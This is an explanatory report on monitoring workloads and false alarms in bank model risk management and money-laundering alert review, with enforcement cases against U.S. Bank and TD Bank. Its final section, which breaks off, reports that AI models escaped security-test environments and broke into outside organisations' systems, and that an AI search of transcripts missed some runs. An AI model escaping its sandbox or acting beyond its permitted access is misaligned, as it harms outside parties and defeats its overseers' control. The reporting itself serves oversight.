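A bank starts with an inventory, a list of its models with enough detail to understand the risks of each. Only listed models get validated, so the definition of a model limits how much there is to review. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies count only complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, notes that this definition is narrower than the one from 2011 and may let banks drop simple rule-based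 systems from full review. But a fixed rule can do great damage, for instance if someone mistypes the limit above which it blocks payments, so a bank that drops one from the inventory needs another way to check it.

The bank then rates each model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio that relies on the model. Purpose is a matter of judgement, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. Either factor can be enough, so a model used for a small portfolio may still rate highly because of its purpose.

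Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. A simple model that prices $20 billion of mortgages could deserve more review than a complex one that forecasts customer visits to a branch. The agencies ask banks to consider both materiality and inherent risk but give no formula for combining them.

A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The last task is easy to neglect. A lending model that starts as a small pilot can later be used to decide a large share of the bank's loans while keeping the rating it received as a pilot.

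Rating models one at a time can also hide a shared weakness. If 20 minor models use the same house-price forecast, one bad forecast will make them all wrong at once. The agencies therefore recommend assessing model risk in aggregate as well.

### Validation, challenge and audit

The rating determines how deeply and how often experts validate the model. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they first check whether its design, data and assumptions make sense (conceptual soundness). They then compare its predictions with actual defaults (outcomes analysis) and keep checking the model as customers and the economy change (ongoing monitoring). Banks usually validate a model before they first use it. If the need is urgent, they can use it earlier, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

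The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find flaws, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the flaws fixed. According to Orrick, SR 11-7 discussed validators' independence in detail, including their reporting lines and pay. The new guidance puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on the reporting structure. This could spare banks some needless bureaucracy, but rigour is much harder for an outsider to check than a reporting line.

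Internal auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's validation process is rigorous and whether staff follow it, rather than repeating the validation. An auditor might pull 15 validation files out of 300 and check that each contains the tests that the bank's policy requires. Checking the process this way saves a lot of specialist time, but a validator who followed every step and reached the wrong conclusion would probably pass the audit.

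### A guide rather than a rule

Banks don't have to follow SR 26-2. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for non-compliance, though they can still act if poor model risk management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes a slightly narrower promise, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". The $30 billion threshold leaves out many more banks than the earlier threshold, which Orrick puts at $1 billion.

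The looser approach is partly a response to how banks had applied SR 11-7. Orrick reports that many banks, especially small community banks, treated it as more prescriptive than the regulators intended. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that examiners would not criticise a bank just for how often it validated, as long as the frequency suited the bank's risks.

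There is little direct evidence that concentrating on material risks catches more serious errors. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, bases her case for it on the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports her saying that supervisors had issued 54 formal findings about the bank since 2019, none of which addressed the interest-rate and liquidity risks central to its failure. This is a good example of reviewers being busy with the wrong things. But Bowman also says that supervisors had known about those risks for at least nine months, so a better ranking would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

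### How much work validation takes

Good public figures on validation backlogs, the size of validation teams or the hours each model takes are hard to find, and banks have little reason to publish them. The most relevant survey is one that Moody's, which sells risk software to banks, carried out with the trade publication Risk.net. *One inventory, one lifecycle*, which Moody's published after SR 26-2 came out, reports that 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks described their model governance as mature, meaning that they had a central inventory, defined tiers, independent validation and oversight. The banks were rating themselves, and a bank can have all of these and still be two years behind on its validations.

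The survey suggests that the workload will grow. Respondents said AI and machine-learning models were the fastest-growing kind, though they still had fewer of them than of older kinds.

A bank can estimate its own workload with simple arithmetic. The hours and intervals below are assumptions for a bank with 300 models, not survey results.

| Materiality | Models | Hours for each review | Frequency | Hours a year |
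|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 400 | Every year | 12,000 |
| Medium | 90 | 200 | Every three years | 6,000 |
| Low | 180 | 10 | Every year | 1,800 |
| Total | 300 | | | 19,800 |

At 2,000 working hours a year each, this workload would take about ten people. Giving every model the full 400 hours each year would take 60. A team of eight would fall behind by 3,800 hours a year, the equivalent of nine or ten high-materiality validations.

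Someone other than a model's owner should set its rating, because the owner has a reason to prefer a lower one. In the table, moving one model from high to medium saves about 333 hours a year and leaves the owner with fewer questions to answer.

### How monitoring creates false flags

Between validations, software calculates metrics for each model, often monthly, and flags a breach if a metric crosses its limit. The flag is a false alarm if the metric crossed the limit by chance when nothing had changed. SR 26-2 lets each bank set its own limits.

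One common metric is the population stability index (PSI). It measures how far the distribution of a model's scores, or of one of its inputs, has moved since the bank built the model. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of customers in each band then (e) with the share now (a):

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose the bands held 30%, 40% and 30% of customers when the bank built the model, and now hold 20%, 40% and 40%. The first band contributes 0.041, the second nothing and the third 0.029, so the PSI is about 0.07. Analysts customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift worth examining, and above 0.25 as a major shift. This population therefore counts as stable, even though the third band's share of customers has risen by 10 percentage points.

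These cut-offs are rules of thumb and ignore the size of the sample. Two random samples from the same population never match exactly, so the PSI is above zero even if nothing has changed. With ten bands and a very large original sample, its average from chance alone is about 9 / n, where n is the number of cases in the month. Multiplying the PSI by n gives a figure that roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which yields these results:

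| Cases in the month | Average PSI if nothing has changed | Chance of exceeding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | Practically zero |

A specialist loan portfolio with 100 applications a month would therefore exceed the 0.1 cut-off by chance about four times a year. With 10,000 applications, a PSI of 0.01 would be far too large to be chance, yet it is only a tenth of the cut-off. Ignoring such a small shift may be reasonable, but the same cut-off that flags only large shifts in the big portfolio mostly flags noise in the small one. One solution is to raise an alarm only when the PSI exceeds both 0.1 and 21.7 / n, where n is the number of applications and 21.7 / n is the level that chance alone exceeds about 1% of the time. For 100 applications, the limit becomes about 0.22.

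Even a real shift doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. If a bank starts lending to students, the PSI will rise, but the model may still predict their defaults well. Accuracy can also fall sharply while the PSI stays near zero, if the same kinds of customers apply as before but more of them lose their jobs. To find out whether accuracy has changed, a bank needs outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with actual defaults.

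Even a small error rate produces many false breaches across a large inventory. If the bank calculates ten metrics a month for each of its 300 models, it runs 36,000 tests a year. If each test has a 1% chance of a false breach, the bank will get about 360 false breaches a year. At four hours to investigate and write up each one, they take 1,440 hours, or nearly three-quarters of one person's time. If the tests' errors are independent, about 70% of the models will have at least one false breach during the year, so whether a model has breached a limit soon stops being a useful way to tell good models from bad ones.

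The bank could spare 1,440 hours, about 7% of the validation workload in the earlier table. A worse problem is that few breaches are real. Suppose a metric has really deteriorated in 36 of the 36,000 tests, and the limits catch 75% of these. Analysts would then investigate about 387 breaches a year to find 27 real ones, and might well start closing breaches after a quick look.

### Fewer false breaches, slower detection

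A bank can reduce false breaches in several ways, but each can delay the discovery of a real problem. To compare them, suppose one metric worsens by three standard errors (three times its typical random variation) and stays there. With a 1% false-breach rate per check, each monthly check has about a 75% chance of catching the change.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false breach in a month's 3,000 tests at 5%, each test can have an error rate of only about 0.0017%. A persistence rule keeps the 1% limit but ignores a breach unless the same metric breaches again the next month. Grouping averages a model's ten metrics into one score and tests only that score.

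| Rule | False breaches a year | Hours spent on them | Average number of monthly checks before a breach counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each metric at 1% | 360 | 1,440 | 1.3 |
| Two breaches in a row | About 4 | 14 | 3.1 |
| Bonferroni correction | Under 1 | 2 | 8 |
| One average score at 1% | 36 | 144 | 12 |

These figures assume that random errors follow a bell curve and are independent from month to month and between metrics. The persistence rule looks best here, but it depends heavily on independence from month to month. If a metric covers the previous 12 months, two consecutive values share 11 months of data, so a false breach in March will often reappear in April. Waiting two extra months also matters more for some models than for others. Analysts may have to wait a year anyway to learn whether borrowers default, while a fraud model that stops working can lose money every day. A sensible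 compromise is to investigate very large breaches at once and wait for a second month only if the breach is small.

Grouping does badly in the table because the nine stable metrics dilute the change in the one that has deteriorated. If all ten metrics worsen by one standard error, however, the average score detects the decline after about 1.3 checks, compared with 1.6 when the metrics are monitored separately. Grouping therefore suits metrics that measure similar things, such as several measures of how well a model ranks borrowers.

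The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It ranks a month's results from most to least surprising and sets the limit so that the expected share of breaches that are false stays below a chosen level. With that level set at 20%, a single real problem among 3,000 tests would take just under five checks to find, rather than eight. The limit also loosens automatically when many metrics deteriorate at once, as they might in a recession.

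A bank can use materiality to choose which rule to apply to each model. Under the cost rule for thresholds, it should accept more false alarms for models whose failure would do more harm. It could keep the plain 1% limit for its 30 most material models and require two breaches in a row for the other 270. That would produce about 39 false breaches a year and take 157 hours, compared with 1,440 if all 300 models used the plain limit. It would add no delay for the 30 most material models.

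### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and AI models other than generative AI and AI agents, which it excludes because they are new and changing quickly. In April the OCC announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information, seeking public comment on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* mentioned the plan on June 12, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued the request since. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks, among other things, how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments.

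The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, when it issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework sets no binding requirements for banks. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), no other federal bank regulator had published a framework specifically for AI.

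The OCC also ranks systems by consequences, but it puts more weight on what a system can do without a person's approval. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank that relied only on SR 26-2's definition might leave the rule-based agent out of its inventory.

The framework includes four example tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier.

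Monitoring these systems is harder than monitoring a credit model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. If an agent handles 100,000 payments and sends five to the wrong account, its accuracy is still 99.995%, so a limit on average accuracy would not catch the problem. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC thinks conventional validation may not be enough, because the systems change often and can answer the same question differently each time. Frequent changes also weaken a persistence rule. If a supplier updates the model every month, two breaches in a row may come from two different versions.

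The framework also affects what counts as a false alarm. Mayer Brown notes that a bank using the framework may treat an agent's action outside its approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A flag on a harmless but unauthorised refund would then be correct, but a bank that looked only for financial loss would record it as a false alarm.

US regulators have also started asking banks how they monitor and approve AI agents' actions and how they can shut the agents down, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). In the OCC's view, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an action, and merely clicking to approve it may not be meaningful oversight. Capacity is the easiest of these to check. If an agent submits 400 actions a day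 for approval and each takes six minutes to judge, reviewing them all takes 40 hours, so a bank with one reviewer on duty can be sure that most of the approvals are given without proper review.

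## Money-laundering alerts in banks: operating data and enforcement cases

Banks have decades of experience with software that searches for money laundering and can easily produce more alerts than their staff can review. A US bank must report any transaction of at least $5,000 that it knows or suspects involves criminal money, or that has no apparent lawful purpose. It sends this suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, for law enforcement agencies to use.

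### From alert to report

Matthew Redhead's working paper *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021), the source of the figures on Swift's site, explains how large banks handle alerts. Redhead had spent seven years in HSBC's financial crime team and interviewed 63 experts for the paper. The Swift Institute funded it, but neither the institute nor Swift reviewed its content.

Most systems rely on rules, such as one that flags sudden activity in an account dormant for years. The software usually checks transactions in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so the money has normally moved by the time anyone reads the alert.

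The largest banks have three levels of reviewers. Level 1 analysts, often new graduates in countries with lower wages, close the obvious false alarms. Level 2 analysts check whether there are real grounds for concern. Level 3 investigators, many of whom come from the police, the military or intelligence agencies, can search more data and recommend whether to file a report.

Managers at Level 1 tend to focus on volume, and a former investigator compared the work to drinking from a fire hose. Redhead found that analysts often become less sensitive to risk as the work becomes routine, and many leave. The least experienced analysts therefore make most of the decisions to close alerts, and experienced investigators never see the alerts those analysts wrongly close.

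Public figures for the hours at each stage are scarce. In an interview with Emerj, an AI director at the consultancy PwC described a bank where each alert took at least 20–30 minutes. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, covered 19 banks that employed over 14,000 people on money-laundering compliance and reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017. At 2,000 working hours per employee, that makes about 1.75 hours per alert. This is a rough upper limit, because these employees also had plenty of other work, such as reporting large cash transactions.

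The hours in this example are assumptions, for a bank that files 400 reports a month:

| Stage | Cases a month | Hours each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Level 2 | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Level 3 | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Total | | | 11,000 |

Only 5% of alerts reach Level 3, but Level 3 review alone accounts for more than a quarter of total review time. A bank that measures workload by the number of alerts will therefore overestimate how much work it can save by removing the easy ones.

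### Where the 90–95% figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 90–95% of alerts are false. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights states this as fact without naming a source. Furst (2017) attributes the figure to PwC in a guest post on the website of DataVisor, which sells detection software. The original source is probably *From Source to Surveillance*, a September 2010 PwC paper about tuning the systems that generate these alerts. It is the oldest source Redhead cites for his range of 70–95%, and the others also come from consultancies (EY, Bain and McKinsey).

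Some sources give higher figures. A consultant claimed in *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence, 2018) that over 95% of alerts are closed at first review and about 98% never lead to a report, but gave no source for either figure. The PwC director interviewed by Emerj described a bank where over 99% of alerts were false. These figures may be right, but they are weak evidence because consultants and vendors have a commercial reason to quote high numbers. A bank that thinks nearly all its alerts are worthless is more likely to buy a new system.

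### What the better counts show

The Bank Policy Institute's survey is more useful because it uses banks' own counts. The 19 banks surveyed filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017, about 4% of the number of alerts. This percentage only approximates precision, because one report can cover several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from staff.

The consultancy EY surveyed banks in late 2017, mainly in Europe and the Middle East. EY (2018) found that the share of alerts leading to reports had not improved since 2014. Redhead quotes the survey's results by type of business.

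| Source | Basis | Alerts that led to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute | Counts from 19 US banks | About 4% |
| EY, retail banking | Survey of banks | 14% |
| EY, corporate banking | Survey of banks | 5% |
| EY, wealth management | Survey of banks | 1% |
| EY, capital markets | Survey of banks | 0.2% |
| Redhead | Estimates from interviews | Usually 2–10% |
| Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence | Consultant's claim, no source | About 2% |

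Retail banking's share is 70 times that of capital markets, so a bank can learn little about its own alerts from an industry-wide average. A bank could also improve its overall figure just by doing more retail business.

The false-alarm share and the share of alerts that become reports don't add up to 100%. At a bank where 70% of alerts are false and 10% become reports, investigators thought the other 20% were unusual enough to deserve attention but not a report. For example, they might have asked another team to review what the bank knew about the customer. Anyone comparing two banks needs to know how each counted these cases.

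Recent figures from supervisors or peer-reviewed research are hard to find. EY (2025) surveyed Nordic banks and found that high false-alarm shares remained a problem and that banks expected more alerts over the next two years, but its public summary gives no percentages. Many banks may not know their own figures. In a survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance data, 71% of participants didn't know how many of their reports were false positives and 78% didn't know how many were false negatives, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

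#### Reports that investigators use

Banks that kept records told the Bank Policy Institute that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their reports. If that share held for all 640,000 reports, about 25,600 led to a follow-up, or one for every 625 alerts. But an agency can search a database of reports and use what it finds without contacting the bank, so follow-up requests probably understate how useful the reports are.

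European estimates have a similar weakness. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate investigative value. Agencies kept most of the others for possible later use. Former senior law enforcement officials interviewed for a 2019 study estimated 1–2%. Redhead notes that such figures are largely guesses because agencies don't usually track how they use reports.

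Banks struggle to improve their rules without feedback on which payments were money laundering. A customer who loses money to fraud will usually call the bank, but nobody calls to confirm that a payment was money laundering. A bank also sees only its own part of a scheme that may run through several banks and countries. More accurate software can't fully make up for the missing feedback or the partial view.

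Referrals from bank staff are sometimes better than software alerts. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50–60% of the cases flagged by branch and other front-office employees become reports. Several law enforcement officers and regulators also found these reports more useful, because they contained more detail. Employees have usually checked for an innocent explanation before they refer a customer, so these cases are already partly reviewed. Referrals also cover only customers whom an employee deals with, so they are a poor replacement for automated monitoring.

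### Testing above and below the line

A bank can check whether a threshold is in the right place by investigating samples from both sides of it. Redhead reports that banks increasingly use this method, which they call above-the-line and below-the-line testing.

Suppose a rule flags customers who deposit over $50,000 in cash in a month. Analysts draw 100 customers at random from those just above that threshold, and another 100 from the 600 customers who deposited between $40,000 and $50,000. They then investigate all 200 as if they were ordinary alerts.

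If 8 of the 100 customers sampled below the threshold lead to reports, the bank is probably missing about 48 reports a month in that band, though with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90. Lowering the threshold to $40,000 would add 600 alerts a month and, at half an hour each, 300 hours of Level 1 work. If none of the 100 customers just above the threshold leads to a report, the bank has a reason to raise it. It should draw a larger sample first, because the true rate could plausibly still be as high as 3%.

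The test works best if reviewers don't know which cases came from below the line, because they may look less carefully if they expect to find nothing. It also relies on the judgement of the bank's usual investigators, so it can't reveal types of laundering they don't recognise. Nor can it find launderers whose behaviour doesn't resemble anything the bank's rules cover.

Protiviti (2023), a consultancy, warns against tuning a system only by the share of alerts that become reports. It recommends also considering how many known warning signs the system covers and how much criticism it draws from auditors and regulators. Coverage is a sensible addition, but a lack of criticism may only mean that regulators don't know how the system works.

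Specialists told Redhead that the technical work of testing a new threshold takes up to a month, but internal approval takes two or three months, partly because of model validation requirements. Those requirements may loosen, since SR 26-2 also withdrew a 2021 statement about applying model risk guidance to these systems. Some banks hardly test their settings at all. Singapore's financial regulator found that many had no schedule for reviewing them, and a software specialist told Redhead that he regularly visited mid-sized firms that still used the software's default settings. Hospital staff also sometimes leave alarm limits at the manufacturer's preset.

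### Three ways to cut the workload

#### Grouping alerts by customer

A customer who triggers three rules in a week can produce three alerts, which three analysts may read separately. Combining them into one case saves time and lets the analyst see the flagged activity together. It also affects the success rate, because if the case leads to a report, the bank can count either one success in one case or one success in three alerts.

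Grouping alerts can turn into suppressing them. A new alert should add information to the customer's case and reopen it if the behaviour has changed. U.S. Bank instead had a rule that blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the rule applied no matter how suspicious the new activity was or whether the first alert had led to a report. A limited 2013 review of three of the bank's searches found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

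#### Scoring alerts

A scoring model estimates how likely each alert is to lead to a report, so that analysts can read the most suspicious alerts first. It learns from people's past decisions to close or report alerts, so it also learns their mistakes. If tired Level 1 analysts have routinely closed a certain kind of alert without looking properly, the model will give similar alerts a low score. It also has no examples from below the alert threshold, so it can rank existing alerts better but can't identify what the rules miss.

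Reports are also scarce in the training data. In an example from the software vendor DataRobot, only 164 of 1,600 alerts led to a report. A rare type of laundering might appear once or never among those 164.

#### Automatic closure

The next step is to let software close the alerts with the lowest scores. If software closed 4,000 of the example bank's 10,000 monthly alerts at Level 1, people would read 40% fewer alerts but save only 2,000 of 11,000 hours, or 18%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the easiest alerts to close are also the quickest to read.

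Analysts can check the software by reviewing a random sample of the alerts it closed. Suppose they review 300 of the 4,000 and find none that should have led to a report. The share of wrongly closed alerts could still be as high as 1%, or 40 a month, which is a tenth of the 400 reports the bank currently files. A sample of 3,000 with no errors would lower the upper limit to 0.1%, but reviewing that many in one month would use up most of the time saved. The bank could spread the sample over ten months, as long as neither the model nor customer behaviour changed much.

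Little published evidence shows how many real cases these methods miss. Redhead describes the early evidence on banks' reforms as broadly positive but limited and anecdotal. A vendor's claim that its product halves false alarms means little unless the vendor also discloses how many reportable alerts the product closed, because closing half of all alerts at random would halve false alarms too, but would also lose half the real cases.

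### U.S. Bank's alert caps

The best public evidence on missed cases comes from an enforcement action against U.S. Bank, which had more than $340 billion in assets in 2012 and only 30 money-laundering investigators. Its software ran 22 types of search for suspicious patterns, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. An employee wrote in notes that staffing levels increasingly determined how many alerts the bank worked on. The bank had good evidence of the cases it missed by limiting alerts to what its staff could review.

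From 2007 the bank ran below-the-line tests on its caps. In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a report. At the banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, about 4% of ordinary alerts did. Under the cost rule for thresholds, leaving the below-the-line transactions unread makes sense only if missing a reportable one is no worse than wasting one review.

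Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had already warned the chief compliance officer in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that the bank would have to review more alerts. The bank kept its caps and stopped the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped them because they kept revealing a problem it wasn't fixing.

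Later reviews found more missed cases:

| Review | What reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Wire transfers, June 2013 | Over 57,000 customers with alerts, possibly including duplicates | The bank had reviewed fewer than 100 |
| Outside consultant, about 2014 | 68 accounts that fell below the alert limits in 2013 | No reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 (38%) |
| Look-back reviews of old transactions | Over 24,000 new alerts | 2,121 late reports covering over $700 million |

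About 9% of the look-back alerts led to reports, compared with 50% in the bank's own tests. The tests sampled activity just below the alert caps, where suspicious cases were probably concentrated, while the look-backs searched 1.7 billion account transactions and two other sets of transactions. The caps accounted for 1,528 of the late reports. Each look-back covered only six months, though the bank had capped alerts for years, so the total number of missed reports was probably much higher.

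The bank's volume of alerts was a problem. Reading 57,000 wire-transfer alerts at half an hour each would take 28,500 hours, or about 14 people for a year. But capping the largest sources of alerts is a bad way to reduce the load, because it cuts alerts regardless of how productive those sources are. The bank could have used its own tests to cut the less useful alerts first and work out how many people it needed for the rest.

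#### How the caps stayed hidden

The OCC, the bank's main regulator, had warned it several times against limiting its monitoring to suit the size of its staff. The chief compliance officer discouraged employees from volunteering information to the OCC and removed references to the caps from a draft presentation for the chief executive. In 2013 a new head of the anti-money-laundering programme wrote that the bank had relied on "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the regulator.

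Validation should have exposed the problem. The OCC found in 2008 that nobody had validated the monitoring software, and in 2010 that the person who validated it also ran it. The software's manager then wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that signing it didn't mean validating anything, so the files would have shown a completed review with two names on it.

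#### The penalties

In February 2018 the bank's parent company agreed with prosecutors to forfeit $528 million. FinCEN assessed a penalty of $185 million, and the OCC assessed one of $75 million. These amounts overlap, because FinCEN required a separate payment of only $70 million as long as the parent company paid what it owed under its agreement with prosecutors.

The bank had saved far less than this on staff. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $171,000 a year per compliance employee, including computer systems. At that rate, doubling the team by adding 30 investigators would have cost about $5 million a year. That might not have been enough, but even adding 150 investigators would have cost about $130 million over five years.

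U.S. Bank also had a recent warning, since Wachovia had paid $160 million in penalties in 2010, partly for capping its alerts. The 2018 settlement also resolved a civil complaint by the Department of Justice. The Department had sought an order requiring U.S. Bank to meet with FinCEN annually for two years, explain why its staffing was sufficient, and describe its independent tests of how it generated and closed alerts.

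In 2020 FinCEN imposed a personal penalty of $450,000 on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. The law firm Willkie (2020) notes that the OCC and two heads of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme had warned about the caps, and that LaFontaine consented to the penalty. Personal liability may make managers take such warnings more seriously, but it may also make them approve more alerts and reports than are useful, since nobody has fined a manager for filing too many.

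### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank's US business went further and left whole categories of transactions out of its automated monitoring. In October 2024 it agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with the Department of Justice, FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Senior executives had enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year.

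Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks* explains that TD Bank chose not to monitor domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and some other types of transaction. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* adds that the bank's internal auditors and regulators had raised concerns, but the monitoring programme hardly changed. The often-reported figure of 92% of transactions unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024 refers to the number of transactions, according to International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*. By value, the unmonitored share was 74%, or $18.3 trillion.

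If the unmonitored transactions had produced alerts at the same rate as the others, the bank would have had about 12 times as many alerts to review. The actual number would probably have been lower, because many of the unmonitored transactions were low-risk. Still, excluding transactions from monitoring can reduce the workload far more than adjusting a threshold, and it leaves no queue of unread alerts for an auditor to notice.

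Below-the-line testing wouldn't have found this gap, because it checks transactions that fall just below a rule's threshold, and no rule covered these. Randomly sampling all transactions would have been an inefficient way to look for suspicious activity, because the suspicious transactions that FinCEN found the bank had failed to report totaled about $1.5 billion, a tiny fraction of the unmonitored $18.3 trillion. It takes much less work to list every type of transaction the bank handles and mark which ones the software monitors.

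U.S. Bank had a smaller gap of the same kind. It let people who weren't its customers send money through a large money transmitter at its branches, but its software didn't monitor these transfers. Branch employees referred suspicious ones to the anti-money-laundering department, which investigated none of these referrals until June 2013. If staff referrals are as productive as Redhead's interviewees think, these cases were among the most worth reviewing. A consultant estimated that the bank had failed to file about 77 reports as a result.

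### The argument over defensive reporting

Banks argue that rules and penalties like these push them to investigate and report too much. Greg Baer, who then led a trade association for large banks, told senators in January 2018 that bank examiners don't see whether a bank's work helps law enforcement, so they judge it by what they can count, such as alerts and reports (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Baer (2017) told the House of Representatives that compliance officers file "defensive" reports to protect themselves in case a customer later turns out to be a criminal. Banks were filing almost two million suspicious activity reports a year.

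If he is right, the share of alerts that become reports overstates the share worth reading, and banks are leaving law enforcement to sort the useful reports from the rest. Several years later, the Bank Policy Institute similarly complained that banks spend immense resources investigating millions of mostly legitimate transactions (quoted in Williams, *Banks Criticize Slow Pace of AML Act Implementation*).

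The argument is persuasive for many ordinary alerts, but it doesn't excuse U.S. Bank. The bank's own investigators decided that half the sampled cases deserved a report, even though their managers were trying to limit the workload, so defensive filing probably doesn't explain the high figure. Low follow-up rates also don't show that a bank can safely file fewer reports, because it would have to identify in advance which ones nobody will need.

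One proposal is to raise the dollar thresholds for reporting. GAO reported in 2020 that doubling them would have reduced the number of suspicious activity reports in 2018 by only 21%, while reducing reports of large cash transactions by 65%. The change would do little to reduce investigators' workload, and it would exempt small payments even when other evidence suggested they were serious.

FinCEN's current proposal, announced in April 2026, concentrates on how regulators judge a bank's programme. It would require a bank to set up a programme based on its own risks and carry it out "in all material respects". According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Banks would have to direct more attention to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk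 ones. Examiners and auditors would be expected not to replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*.

A cap like U.S. Bank's would probably still break the rules. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists repeated failure to carry out controls because of inadequate resources as an example of a material failure. But a bank could present a cap as a judgement about risk, and examiners with less room to question such judgements would need strong evidence against it. Below-the-line tests could provide that evidence, as long as the bank can't stop running them when the results count against the cap.

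The proposal largely fails to address the lack of feedback. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't change the requirements for suspicious activity reports, make law enforcement more open about how it uses them, or address banks' use of AI tools. Banks would have more freedom to decide which alerts matter but little new information to guide those decisions.

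FinCEN took comments on the proposed rule until June 9, 2026. In *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, Haque (2026) still described the overhaul as a proposal in late October and reported a debate about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. If FinCEN adopts the rule as written, it will take effect 12 months after the final version comes out, so banks will not have to comply before late 2027.

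## AI deployments: developers' reports on flagged transcripts and missed warnings

U.S. Bank's missed alerts became public because regulators could demand its test results and internal notes. AI developers' reports are mostly voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed ones in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

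### Anthropic's search for break-ins

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and identified three incidents on the second. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

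At five minutes per run, people would have needed about 11,750 hours to read all of these transcripts. Anthropic had an AI agent search them instead, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, staff discovered that the search had not covered a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. They found a fourth incident among these transcripts, dating from January. As with TD Bank's unmonitored transactions, a better threshold would not have closed this gap.

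Anthropic then cast a much wider net:

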